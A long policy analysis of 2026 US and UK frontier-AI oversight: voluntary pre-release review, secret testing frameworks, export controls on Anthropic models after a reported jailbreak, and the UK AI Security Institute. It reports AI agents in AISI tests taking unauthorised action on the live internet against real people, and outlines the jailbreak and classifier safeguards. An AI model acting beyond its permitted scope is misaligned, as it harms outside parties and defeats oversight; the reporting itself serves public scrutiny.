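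Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* describes the change as a compromise between officials who worried about security and officials who opposed regulation. That is plausible, but the administration cut the government's time with a model by two-thirds without publishing the draft or the objections to it. In ordinary rule-making, an agency usually publishes its proposal and people object in writing, so outsiders can compare the objections with the final text.

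### A developer's path through the process

Suppose the developer of Heron, the invented model, plans to release it to trusted partners on 1 March and to the public on 1 May. The developer first asks the government whether Heron is covered. The NSA director decides using a test and a threshold that the developer may never see, and the order sets no deadline for his answer. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so the developer can request an explanation but cannot insist on one. As Tillipman points out, the order does not require the director to wait for a request, so he could designate a model whose developer had never asked.

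If Heron is covered, its developer may give the government access from 30 January. The order requires protection for the company's secrets during this time. It doesn't state what officials should look for, which results would be unacceptable, or what the developer should do about them. On the last day, officials might say Heron is too dangerous to release, but the order would give them no power to stop the developer from releasing it.

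The developer and the government then choose the partners. Their choice could give one bank a large advantage over a rival left off the list. A bank that receives Heron in March has two months to fix its systems before the public gets the model. The Federation of American Scientists objects that nobody can properly assess an organisation's eligibility because the order contains no criteria.

| Step | Public criterion | Deadline for officials | Duty to give reasons |
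|---|---|---|---|
| Designation as a covered frontier model | None; the test and threshold are classified | None | None |
| Government access before partners | None for judging the results | Access lasts 30 days at most | None |
| Choice of trusted partners | None beyond the general aims of innovation and security | None | None |
| Release to partners, then to the public | None, because the order requires no approval | None | None |

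The process includes no appeal at any step. Under Section 5, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. A company that lost a federal contract over Heron's status could use the ordinary procedures for contract disputes, but Tillipman doubts that these would cover the classified test behind the decision.

The 30-day period ends with release to trusted partners, as Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains. Many accounts get this wrong. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*, for instance, describes a 30-day review "before any public release". Under the order, the government can see Heron on 30 January, before any partner does. On the mistaken reading, it would first see Heron on 1 April, after the partners had already used it for a month. Thirty days is also a maximum, and the order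 does not limit the time between release to partners and release to the public, so the whole process could take much longer than a month. A developer could also legally publish Heron without waiting at all, because the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes.

### The framework of August 2026

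The framework could have filled many of these gaps. But when the White House announced on 3 August that it was finished, officials would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, White House staff went over it with invited companies. Most of what the public knows about its contents comes from unnamed sources who described it to Axios.

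According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". The order bases the designation on cyber capabilities alone, whereas a national security risk could also be biological, or any other risk that concerns an official.

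The order makes no exception for open models, but the framework leaves them out and states that nothing in it restricts them after their release. The exemption is difficult to defend on security grounds alone. A check before release is more valuable for open models because nobody can recall them, whereas a developer that discovers a danger in a closed model can switch it off. The commercial argument for the exemption is stronger. Chinese developers release capable open models and are unlikely to submit them to the NSA, so testing open models would probably delay only their American competitors.

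Staff from the chip company Nvidia attended the August meetings. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who favours open models, had met Trump and Lutnick the week before, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). That meeting doesn't show that he asked for the exemption for open models, and because the framework is secret, officials have not had to justify the exemption publicly. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reports that by 5 August the administration was already considering whether to include open models.

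The reported rules also require the government to store models in high-security environments, limit which employees can use them and keep detailed logs of access. Various administration officials reportedly conduct the review, with no single office in charge. That might prevent one official from dictating the outcome, but it also makes responsibility hard to assign. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to their final form as possible. Testing a nearly final model gives a better idea of what the public will receive, but by then the developer has spent its money and perhaps announced a launch date, so even a short informal delay would be expensive.

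Reports conflict about how much the largest developers influenced the text. Fortune (2026), citing Politico, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft in late July and submitted edits. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported on the day of the meeting that the same three companies and Meta had not yet seen details. Both reports could be true if the companies edited an early draft but had not seen the final version.

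### Requests for publication

The administration's defenders said the secrecy was needed for national security and because the framework is still changing. National security is a good reason to hide the test, since attackers could learn from it which methods the government can detect, but it doesn't explain why the procedure is also secret. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, drew this distinction when he told The Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". Ongoing changes to the framework are a weaker reason for secrecy, since governments regularly publish rules and then amend them.

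Secrecy also works against the framework's purpose because participation is voluntary. Semafor reported concern in the industry that companies outside the briefings would not join because they knew too little about the terms.

The five Democratic senators who complained of a "black-box" process on 3 August asked about almost every gap in the table. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Senator Gillibrand's office, they asked which officials make the decisions, by what public standards, and whether independent experts can take part in the testing. They also asked how a company can submit technical evidence or request reconsideration, and how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable capability, so that developers with comparable models are treated the same.

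The senators' seventh question was about informal pressure. They asked what law allows an official to tell a company to change its model while mentioning a possible export control, and how the government records such conversations. A conversation like this could influence a release more than the formal review and leave outsiders nothing to examine. The senators gave the administration 30 days to answer and said the process ultimately needed a statute.

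In September more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked for the framework's release, as Gold reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026). Neither the government nor the companies have to publish a review's results, or even disclose that it took place, according to CBS News's *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI chose to disclose that it had submitted its Astra model, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process "productive". The White House did not answer CBS News's repeated requests for comment. On 6 October two more Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal, asked about the industry's influence on the framework, which was still unreleased, according to Gold's *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026).

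The testing framework remained unpublished a week later, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covers. It seems not to have been released by early December. The White House has been more open about a separate document, the Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments to internal controls, audits and outside evaluation. On 3 December, the White House announced dates for some of these commitments, such as hiring an external auditor by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The Accord concerns how companies check themselves, so it doesn't answer the questions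 about how the government tests their models.

### Too much discretion, or too little force

Some critics of the order think it gives a president too much leverage over developers. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute warned, in remarks that Tom's Hardware reprinted, that a government role in choosing partners could lead to "weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, adds that officials need not give Congress even an unclassified summary, and that Congress's audit office has no role. As a result, nobody outside the process can check whether officials treat similar models alike.

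Tillipman, who specialises in government contracts, explains that the federal government has leverage over the main frontier developers, even though participation in the review is voluntary, because they all sell to it and want to sell more. An agency buying an AI system can make participation a condition of the contract or give participants a better technical rating. The second method is often more powerful at first, because companies adapt to it before anyone has announced a requirement.

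FedRAMP, the federal programme for checking the security of cloud services, is a precedent. It began as White House guidance, became a practical necessity for anyone selling those services to the government, and later became law. Contract terms can also reach developers that have no federal customers, because a contractor may have to demand the same commitments from its suppliers. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum directing defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with its AI policies.

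Senator Warren made the opposite complaint in a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published on 8 June, objecting that the review is "entirely optional". The Congressional Research Service also sees gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, and adds that the criteria could be too narrow or the review too short to find the risks.

Defenders see the order as a light measure against a specific danger. It concerns cyber capabilities, limits the government to 30 days and leaves the release decision to the developer. National Law Review calls this a "regulatory middle ground". Altman wrote that the order "gets the balance right", and Anthropic also welcomed it. Tillipman suspects that companies liked it partly because they would help write the terms and partly because accepting a voluntary process is the best argument against a mandatory one. The second motive doesn't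 fit OpenAI very well, since Altman went to Congress the day after the signing to promote proposals that included mandatory review.

The two criticisms are compatible because they apply to different developers. Companies that depend on federal contracts can hardly refuse the review, even if their models are safe, while foreign companies and those with no federal business can ignore it, even if their models are dangerous. The process is therefore most likely to miss the developers that worry Warren, and it gives a president influence over those that cooperate. The defenders' case was stronger for the order as written than it is for the framework, because the framework apparently extends beyond cyber risks and voters cannot read it.

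### Whether mandatory rules would leave less room for favour

Suppose Heron has a rival, Egret, and both models solve 58 of 100 dangerous tasks, but the president dislikes Heron's developer and likes Egret's. Under the present process, officials could designate Heron but not Egret, and set difficult terms for Heron's developer. The public would not learn of either decision unless somebody leaked it, and Heron's developer would not know Egret's score.

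Now suppose the law forbids the release of any model that solves 50 or more tasks, and requires officials to publish the scores and their reasons within 30 days. If Egret goes on sale despite its score of 58, Heron's developer can cite that score in court. Officials could still help Egret by testing it less thoroughly, unless the law also specifies how thorough the tests must be. But they would have to do this on the record, and a competitor would have every reason to look for it.

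Most of this protection comes from published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal, and a mandatory review guards against political favour only if the law also provides them. A mandatory review with a secret threshold would be worse for Heron's developer than the present order, because officials could legally keep the model off the market for as long as they liked. A voluntary process with published rules would leave less room for favour than either, since the developer could compare its treatment with Egret's and could also withdraw. But a reckless developer could withdraw too, which is Warren's objection. The case for mandatory rules therefore depends on the danger from developers who refuse to cooperate.

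A statute would also have to restrict the government's existing powers over AI models. Otherwise, a president who could not lawfully refuse Heron under the published rules could still threaten its developer's contracts or restrict foreigners' access to the model through export controls.

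## The US restrictions on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

Export controls require a company to get a licence before it sends sensitive technology to foreigners. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied them to two Anthropic models, and within hours no customer anywhere could use either one. Two weeks later OpenAI held back its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Officials published no standard or test result for either decision, so outsiders can judge the decisions mainly by comparing how the government treated the two companies.

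### Four weeks in June and July

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive work.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, but also competes with it. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and a 24-hour scramble followed, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026).

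At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to let any foreign national, including its own employees, use either model inside or outside the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) puts the time to comply at 90 minutes. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone.

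On 26 June Lutnick allowed selected American companies and government agencies to use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to the public on 26 June. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, OpenAI instead gave a small group of partners a preview, told the government who they were, and said officials had requested this. Altman called the change "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, so the public waited at least 12 days.

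### How an export control stops a domestic release

People use Fable 5 over the internet and never receive a copy of it, so it is not obvious what Anthropic was exporting. But under American rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). On the government's reading of the rule, if a Canadian engineer on a work visa in Seattle asks Fable 5 to repair a program, Anthropic has exported something to Canada. Her American colleague may use the model freely, but Anthropic cannot tell their requests apart. Because a mistake could bring criminal penalties, Anthropic's only safe course was to cut off both of them.

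The control also applied to indirect use. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned companies that they could break the rule if a sales or coding tool automatically passed a foreign employee's request to the model. The firm calls the control the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

The government could act this fast because it used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence from now on. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that such letters avoid the public notice and comment of ordinary rule-making, and that the department had already used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. The letter to Anthropic required an "individually-validated license", so for 18 days two AI models were subject to actual licensing in the United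 States. OpenAI's wait for a go-ahead is an example of de facto licensing.

### The legal authority and the review open to Anthropic

Lutnick cited two provisions, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The first is a regulation on military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Yet the order covered foreign nationals from every country, and the letter did not explain what military-intelligence use the models made possible. The second is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that permits "interim controls" on emerging technology essential to national security. Four members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask whether he had first completed the consultation and public notice that the Act requires (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department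 on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

Even if both provisions applied, the department would still have to show that using a model counts as an export. Harvard Law Review doubts that it does. Users receive answers, but not the model's code or weights (the numbers it learned in training). The department has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules and has written that potential access to technology is not a release of it. The department's best reply concerns distillation, in which a rival developer sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. But the rules already exclude a program's compiled code from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can work back from it to the source code. It would be odd to treat distillation, which is also laborious and imperfect, more strictly.

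Rozenshtein is more sympathetic and calls the legal authority plausible. Export control rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and cyberattack tools can be controlled items, so some of a model's answers might count as technology. That would justify controlling those answers, but it would justify banning all foreign use only if Anthropic's safeguards could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest, which the two sides disputed. He also points out that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access because existing rules had not traditionally covered it.

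Anthropic had very little opportunity to contest the order. The letter told it to apply for a licence from the same department that had just imposed the licence requirement. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the general law on judicial review of agencies, so a company that sues usually has to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order "exceeds every source of statutory authority on which it could conceivably rest". According to Rasser, it also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires the executive to have clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court had used that doctrine in February to strike down Trump's emergency tariffs.

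Anthropic obeyed the order and negotiated. This was probably sensible, since a lawsuit could easily have lasted longer than the ban. It also meant that no court ruled on the order while it was in force.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

Lutnick's letter did not mention cybersecurity, according to Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, cited that concern, writing that a trusted partner had shown a jailbreak that allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. An anonymous White House official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to a Politico report quoted in Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

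Anthropic described a much smaller problem. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, says that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. It also says that the technique had revealed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. On 30 June the company added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

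Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the exploit code, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5. If this is right, attackers could still get everything in Amazon's report despite the ban. RANE's *U.S. Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026) reports that the White House worried about Chinese access, but if so, a Chinese user could have got the same help from a Chinese model.

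Anthropic had a great deal of money at stake in this argument, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter making the same case. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a security researcher who had reviewed the findings and thought Amazon's team was only asking "questions normal defenders would ask AI".

There was still reason to worry. Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and nearly all human experts. Its predecessor, Mythos Preview, had already ranked first when CAISI compared models at building attacks on Chrome. Only the safeguards kept this ability from the public, so an official who heard that someone had bypassed them once could reasonably ask what else the same method might make the model do.

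Anthropic's answer depends on its classifiers, the separate filters around the model. The company sets them to block many harmless requests too, so that a trick that just gets past them usually unlocks something harmless. It calls these blocked harmless requests the safety margin, and says the Amazon technique falls within it. The serious danger would be a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of attacks at once. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

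Whether Amazon's trick could have grown into something broader was a technical question, and a few days of testing might have settled it.

### Who decided, and how much the tests counted

CAISI had the staff to do that testing, but officials seem to have paid little attention to its earlier look at the model. Transformer, citing Politico, lists the officials who weighed in at the start as Bessent, Lutnick, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, Commerce Department export controls head Jeffrey Kessler, and three White House staff members. The list does not include Chris Fall, then the head of CAISI. He met Anthropic's technical staff and administration officials the following Monday, three days after the ban began.

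The same people reversed the decision. Bessent, who had received Amazon's findings, and Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff, pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

Testing played a larger part in the settlement. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases and passes the request to the weaker Opus 4.8. The change also caused more interruptions to ordinary programming work. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI has not published these results. If Anthropic's summary is fair, the government's own experts thought well of the old safeguards, whose supposed weakness had been the justification for emergency action.

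The terms went well beyond fixing the flaw. The Atlantic Council reports that Lutnick's letter lifting the controls recorded Anthropic's agreement to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Mythos 5 remained restricted to approved American organisations. Anthropic also promised officials expanded early access to its most advanced models, a large amount of computing power for government testing, and staff to work beside the testers. Some of this continued older cooperation, but promises about future models do nothing to fix a jailbreak in Fable 5. The government had used an export ban to obtain much of what the executive order asks developers to provide voluntarily.

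### A test of consistency

Two later models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, came out after the voluntary framework was in place and belong in the same comparison. An empty cell in the table is not evidence that officials treated a model leniently.

| Model | Legal instrument | Stated reason | Length of delay | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export control letter | A jailbreak, according to officials; the letter did not mention it | 19 days for Fable 5; 14 days for the first organisations to regain Mythos 5 | The letter, which Bloomberg published; Anthropic's account of its own and CAISI's tests |
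| GPT-5.6 | No known order; OpenAI accepted a request | | At least 12 days for the public; none for selected partners | Statements by OpenAI and Altman; Axios' report of the approval |
| GPT-6 Astra | Voluntary review | | | OpenAI's disclosure of the review |
| Gemini 4 Argon | | | | |

The public waited roughly as long for GPT-5.6 as for the return of Fable 5, but OpenAI had a much easier time than Anthropic. OpenAI could still launch to its chosen partners on the planned day, and nobody is known to have threatened it with prosecution. Anthropic had to withdraw a product from paying customers in the middle of their work. Legion LegalTech told the court that losing the model was endangering its business.

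Some of this difference would be reasonable under any government. Officials can ask a developer to postpone a launch, but they may need an order to get a model withdrawn once it is on sale. If Sacks is right that Anthropic had refused a request, that refusal also led to the harsher measure.

The treatment of older models is harder to explain. If the ability in Amazon's report was dangerous enough to justify a ban, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 should also have gone offline, and neither did. This looks inconsistent, but not like favouritism towards OpenAI, because Opus 4.8 is Anthropic's own model. Officials may have been applying a different rule that restricts any new model whose cyber abilities exceed those of models already on the market, which would fit the restriction of GPT-5.6 two weeks later. But nobody has published such a rule, and according to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had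 no plans in mid-June to put export controls on other models with comparable abilities.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The suspicion of retaliation comes from a dispute that began four months before the ban. Anthropic held a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful use" of the models, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

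On 27 February Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. In March the government designated it a supply chain risk under two statutes. The Pentagon then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and forbade contractors to use them in defence work. Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, which reached opposite results.

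In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The statute in her case defines a supply chain risk as sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", and she held that a supplier openly enforcing its contract terms does not fit that definition. She also found that the government had unconstitutionally punished the company for its public criticism. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her as writing that the government's actions came from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic". She permanently barred the government from enforcing the designation in her case.

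The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The statute behind that designation covers any person who might "otherwise manipulate" a product, and the majority decided that training a model to refuse certain tasks is manipulation. It held that Anthropic's good intentions made no difference, because the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The majority also saw "no causal connection" between Anthropic's public statements and the designation, and attributed the designation to the failed contract talks. HSF Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that this contradicts the Californian finding of retaliation. Trump had nominated both judges in the majority. Karen LeCraft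 Henderson, a George H. W. Bush nominee, dissented, reasoning that the law does not cover a contractor that honestly enforces its restrictions.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 18 November the administration urged the judges to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the judges would probably agree to rehear it, since the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In late November one designation was void and the other was still in force.

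Neither court case concerned Fable 5. Judge Lin's finding makes retaliation in June more believable, because it involves the same company and the same administration three months earlier. But her finding was about the Pentagon. The Commerce Department had a testing agreement with Anthropic throughout, and Politico's list of participants in the June discussions does not include Hegseth. He celebrated the ban afterwards, writing of the company's earlier expulsion that "every passing day proves why that was the right move", but this shows little more than that he was pleased with the result. The White House's removal of a former Anthropic researcher from CAISI in April is more direct evidence of hostility among people near the decision.

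### Retaliation or a real security concern

The delay to GPT-5.6 is the best argument that the government was not retaliating against Anthropic. OpenAI was on much better terms with the administration, and had signed a contract for classified military work a day after the government turned against Anthropic. An administration that only wanted to hurt Anthropic had no obvious reason to delay a model from Anthropic's main competitor. The quick settlement also fits a security concern better than retaliation. Even the Center for American Progress, which is very critical of Trump's policy, accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

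The timing of OpenAI's restriction weakens the argument. The restriction came after two weeks of complaints that the government had singled out one company, when restricting a second would have helped officials look even-handed. OpenAI had also just seen what could happen to a developer that resisted.

Two features of the June order make little sense as security measures. It barred Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including people needed to repair the flaw, from accessing the models, and Lutnick exempted them only on 26 June. It also omitted the technical details Anthropic needed to fix the problem. Both mistakes could be due to haste or to indifference to harming a disliked company.

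The most likely explanation is that officials were genuinely alarmed and that hostility toward the developer made their reaction worse. A credible company told them that the safeguards on the most dangerous model on the market had failed, and they had no agreed way to check the claim. The president had also publicly denounced the developer, so they were little inclined to wait through the weekend before acting. Rasser thinks the process was indefensible whatever the motive, because a competitor's private report to a cabinet secretary led to a worldwide shutdown with no public written record and no independent validation.

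Several records could show whether Sacks's account is right. The four House members asked when officials first raised their concerns with Anthropic, whether they had asked for a voluntary pause, and whether they had shared their evidence. If messages from 11 and 12 June show specific requests and refusals, his account is largely correct. If officials made their first specific demand in the letter itself, the letter was not a "last resort".

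CAISI's results would also help establish the motive for the order. If its testers had told the White House beforehand that Amazon's technique unlocked abilities found in no other model, the claim that the order was retaliation would be weak. If they had called the flaw minor, or if nobody had asked them, a security motive would be much harder to believe. It would also help to know whether any official had the technique tried on GPT-5.5 before 12 June, and what reason the government gave OpenAI for delaying GPT-5.6.

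The clearest evidence would come from the government's response to a similar jailbreak in a model made by a company the president likes. To compare the two cases fairly, outsiders would need to know that the flaws were about equally serious, and the industry has no agreed scale for measuring seriousness. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily someone could find it. On Anthropic's account of its tests, the Amazon technique would score close to zero on the first measure. Developers have an interest in a scale that makes their flaws look small, so somebody else would have to do the scoring.

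## The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's AISI could do that scoring without working for a developer or for the US president. It had attacked Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* calls it the best-funded government AI body in the world. But AISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees, and in September 2026 it emerged that the White House had asked two American developers to withhold their newest models from the institute.

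### Legal status and funding

AISI is a research organisation inside the British government. A minister said in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute* (2025) that its job is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI and to develop ways of reducing them. No Act of Parliament sets out its duties, protects its directors from dismissal or obliges a developer to cooperate. AISI can tell a company that a model is dangerous but cannot stop its release.

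The latest official figures do not show AISI's funding separately. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office, in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), announced that the Budget had added £500 million to the £200 million from the last Spending Review. The new money has to cover testing frontier AI, building cyber defences that use AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

AP's and Transformer's comparisons with CAISI imply that AISI has between $80 million and $90 million a year, so the £500 million must either cover several years or go mostly to other bodies.

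### From safety to security

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up AISI in 2023, and Labour kept it after winning the July 2024 election. Ian Hogarth, who had chaired it under the Conservatives, was still chair in February 2025. Labour had therefore kept him longer than the six months that Hanretty and Koop use in their test for political control.

Labour changed the institute's name and remit. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. He gave his reasons ten days later in *Letter AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), addressed to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee. The institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech, which other programmes in his department would handle. It would continue to study chemical and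 biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the possibility that advanced models might become dangerous without human direction. Kyle also added a team on criminal misuse, which would work with the Home Office on problems such as fraud and child sexual abuse. He had "instructed the Institute" to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether open or closed.

AISI also changed its website. Politico's comparison, quoted in Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun*, found that the institute had removed references to AI causing "unequal outcomes", no longer gave "public accountability" as a reason for evaluating models, and now wrote of keeping the public "safe and secure".

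Kyle said the change matched what the public expected of such an institute. Transformer wrote that it was mostly an attempt to please Donald Trump, who had returned to office the month before, but welcomed the result because it left AISI free to concentrate on catastrophic risks. The evidence for that motive is circumstantial: Kyle dropped the subjects that Trump's officials most disliked, and less than four months later the US government removed "safety" from the name of its own institute. Either way, a minister had redefined the work of a scientific body without a vote in Parliament.

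AISI's later publications fit the new remit fairly well. In July 2026 it published its joint assessment with CAISI of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in line with Kyle's instruction about foreign models. It also kept working on loss of control, although it might have used the word "security" to justify stopping. In November its directors wrote to the prime minister that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control*.

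### What AISI publishes, and what follows

AISI's most detailed disclosure of the summer was about a failure in its own testing. Its *Incident Report* explains that AISI switches off some safety filters for its tests, as CAISI does, and also gives the models access to the open internet.

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. Testers had set several models the same cyber security challenge and run it 122 times. In 10 of those runs, an agent had taken unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and published an account with a full technical report a week later.

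The disclosure is modest evidence of independence. It embarrassed AISI and the government that runs it, and it came when CAISI had nearly stopped publishing. But AISI might have had little choice, since the people and organisations affected could have discovered what had happened and complained in public. A better test would be whether AISI published a finding that ministers wanted to hide and that nobody else was likely to discover.

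Releases that AISI's results changed are harder to find. Anthropic had already decided to hold Mythos Preview back from general release when it gave the model to a small group of testers that included AISI. AISI found the model "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier one, and this finding influenced the government's advice to companies. Wiggin's *Cyber security government publishes open letter to businesses* describes how ministers quoted it in an open letter warning British businesses about the growing danger.

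AISI also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it to the public in September. The testing may still have been useful even though the release went ahead. Developers' own documents list vulnerabilities that AISI found in other models, and a company can fix such faults without postponing a launch. But when a company fixes them quietly, outsiders cannot tell how serious the faults were or whether the company fixed them all.

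Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before release, and that this had helped identify risks in advance. Four days earlier, the US government had ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals. AISI's early access gave Britain some warning about the models, but no say in whether people in Britain could use them.

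### The White House's request

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved American organisations only. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this was the first time Anthropic had released a model without letting AISI test it beforehand. Anthropic did not explain why. Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to withhold access, but they had no confirmation, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the Azerbaijani outlet Minval Politika in *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*.

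In late September, Politico reported that the US Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes an unnamed senior American official, who said the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. The official said this was because "they're American companies" and claimed the same policy had applied to every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

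The official's claim is compatible with AISI's earlier access, because American testers could have examined Fable 5 and Astra first and still left AISI time before the release. But British officials were alarmed to lose Mythos 5.1, which suggests that at least the strictness of the policy was new to them.

The American reason is plausible, because a model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software would be valuable to any foreign intelligence service, even a friendly one. A head start of a few days for American agencies would do AISI little harm, but a longer one would leave Britain with less time to repair its own systems before attackers had similar tools. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that British officials used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in two government trials.

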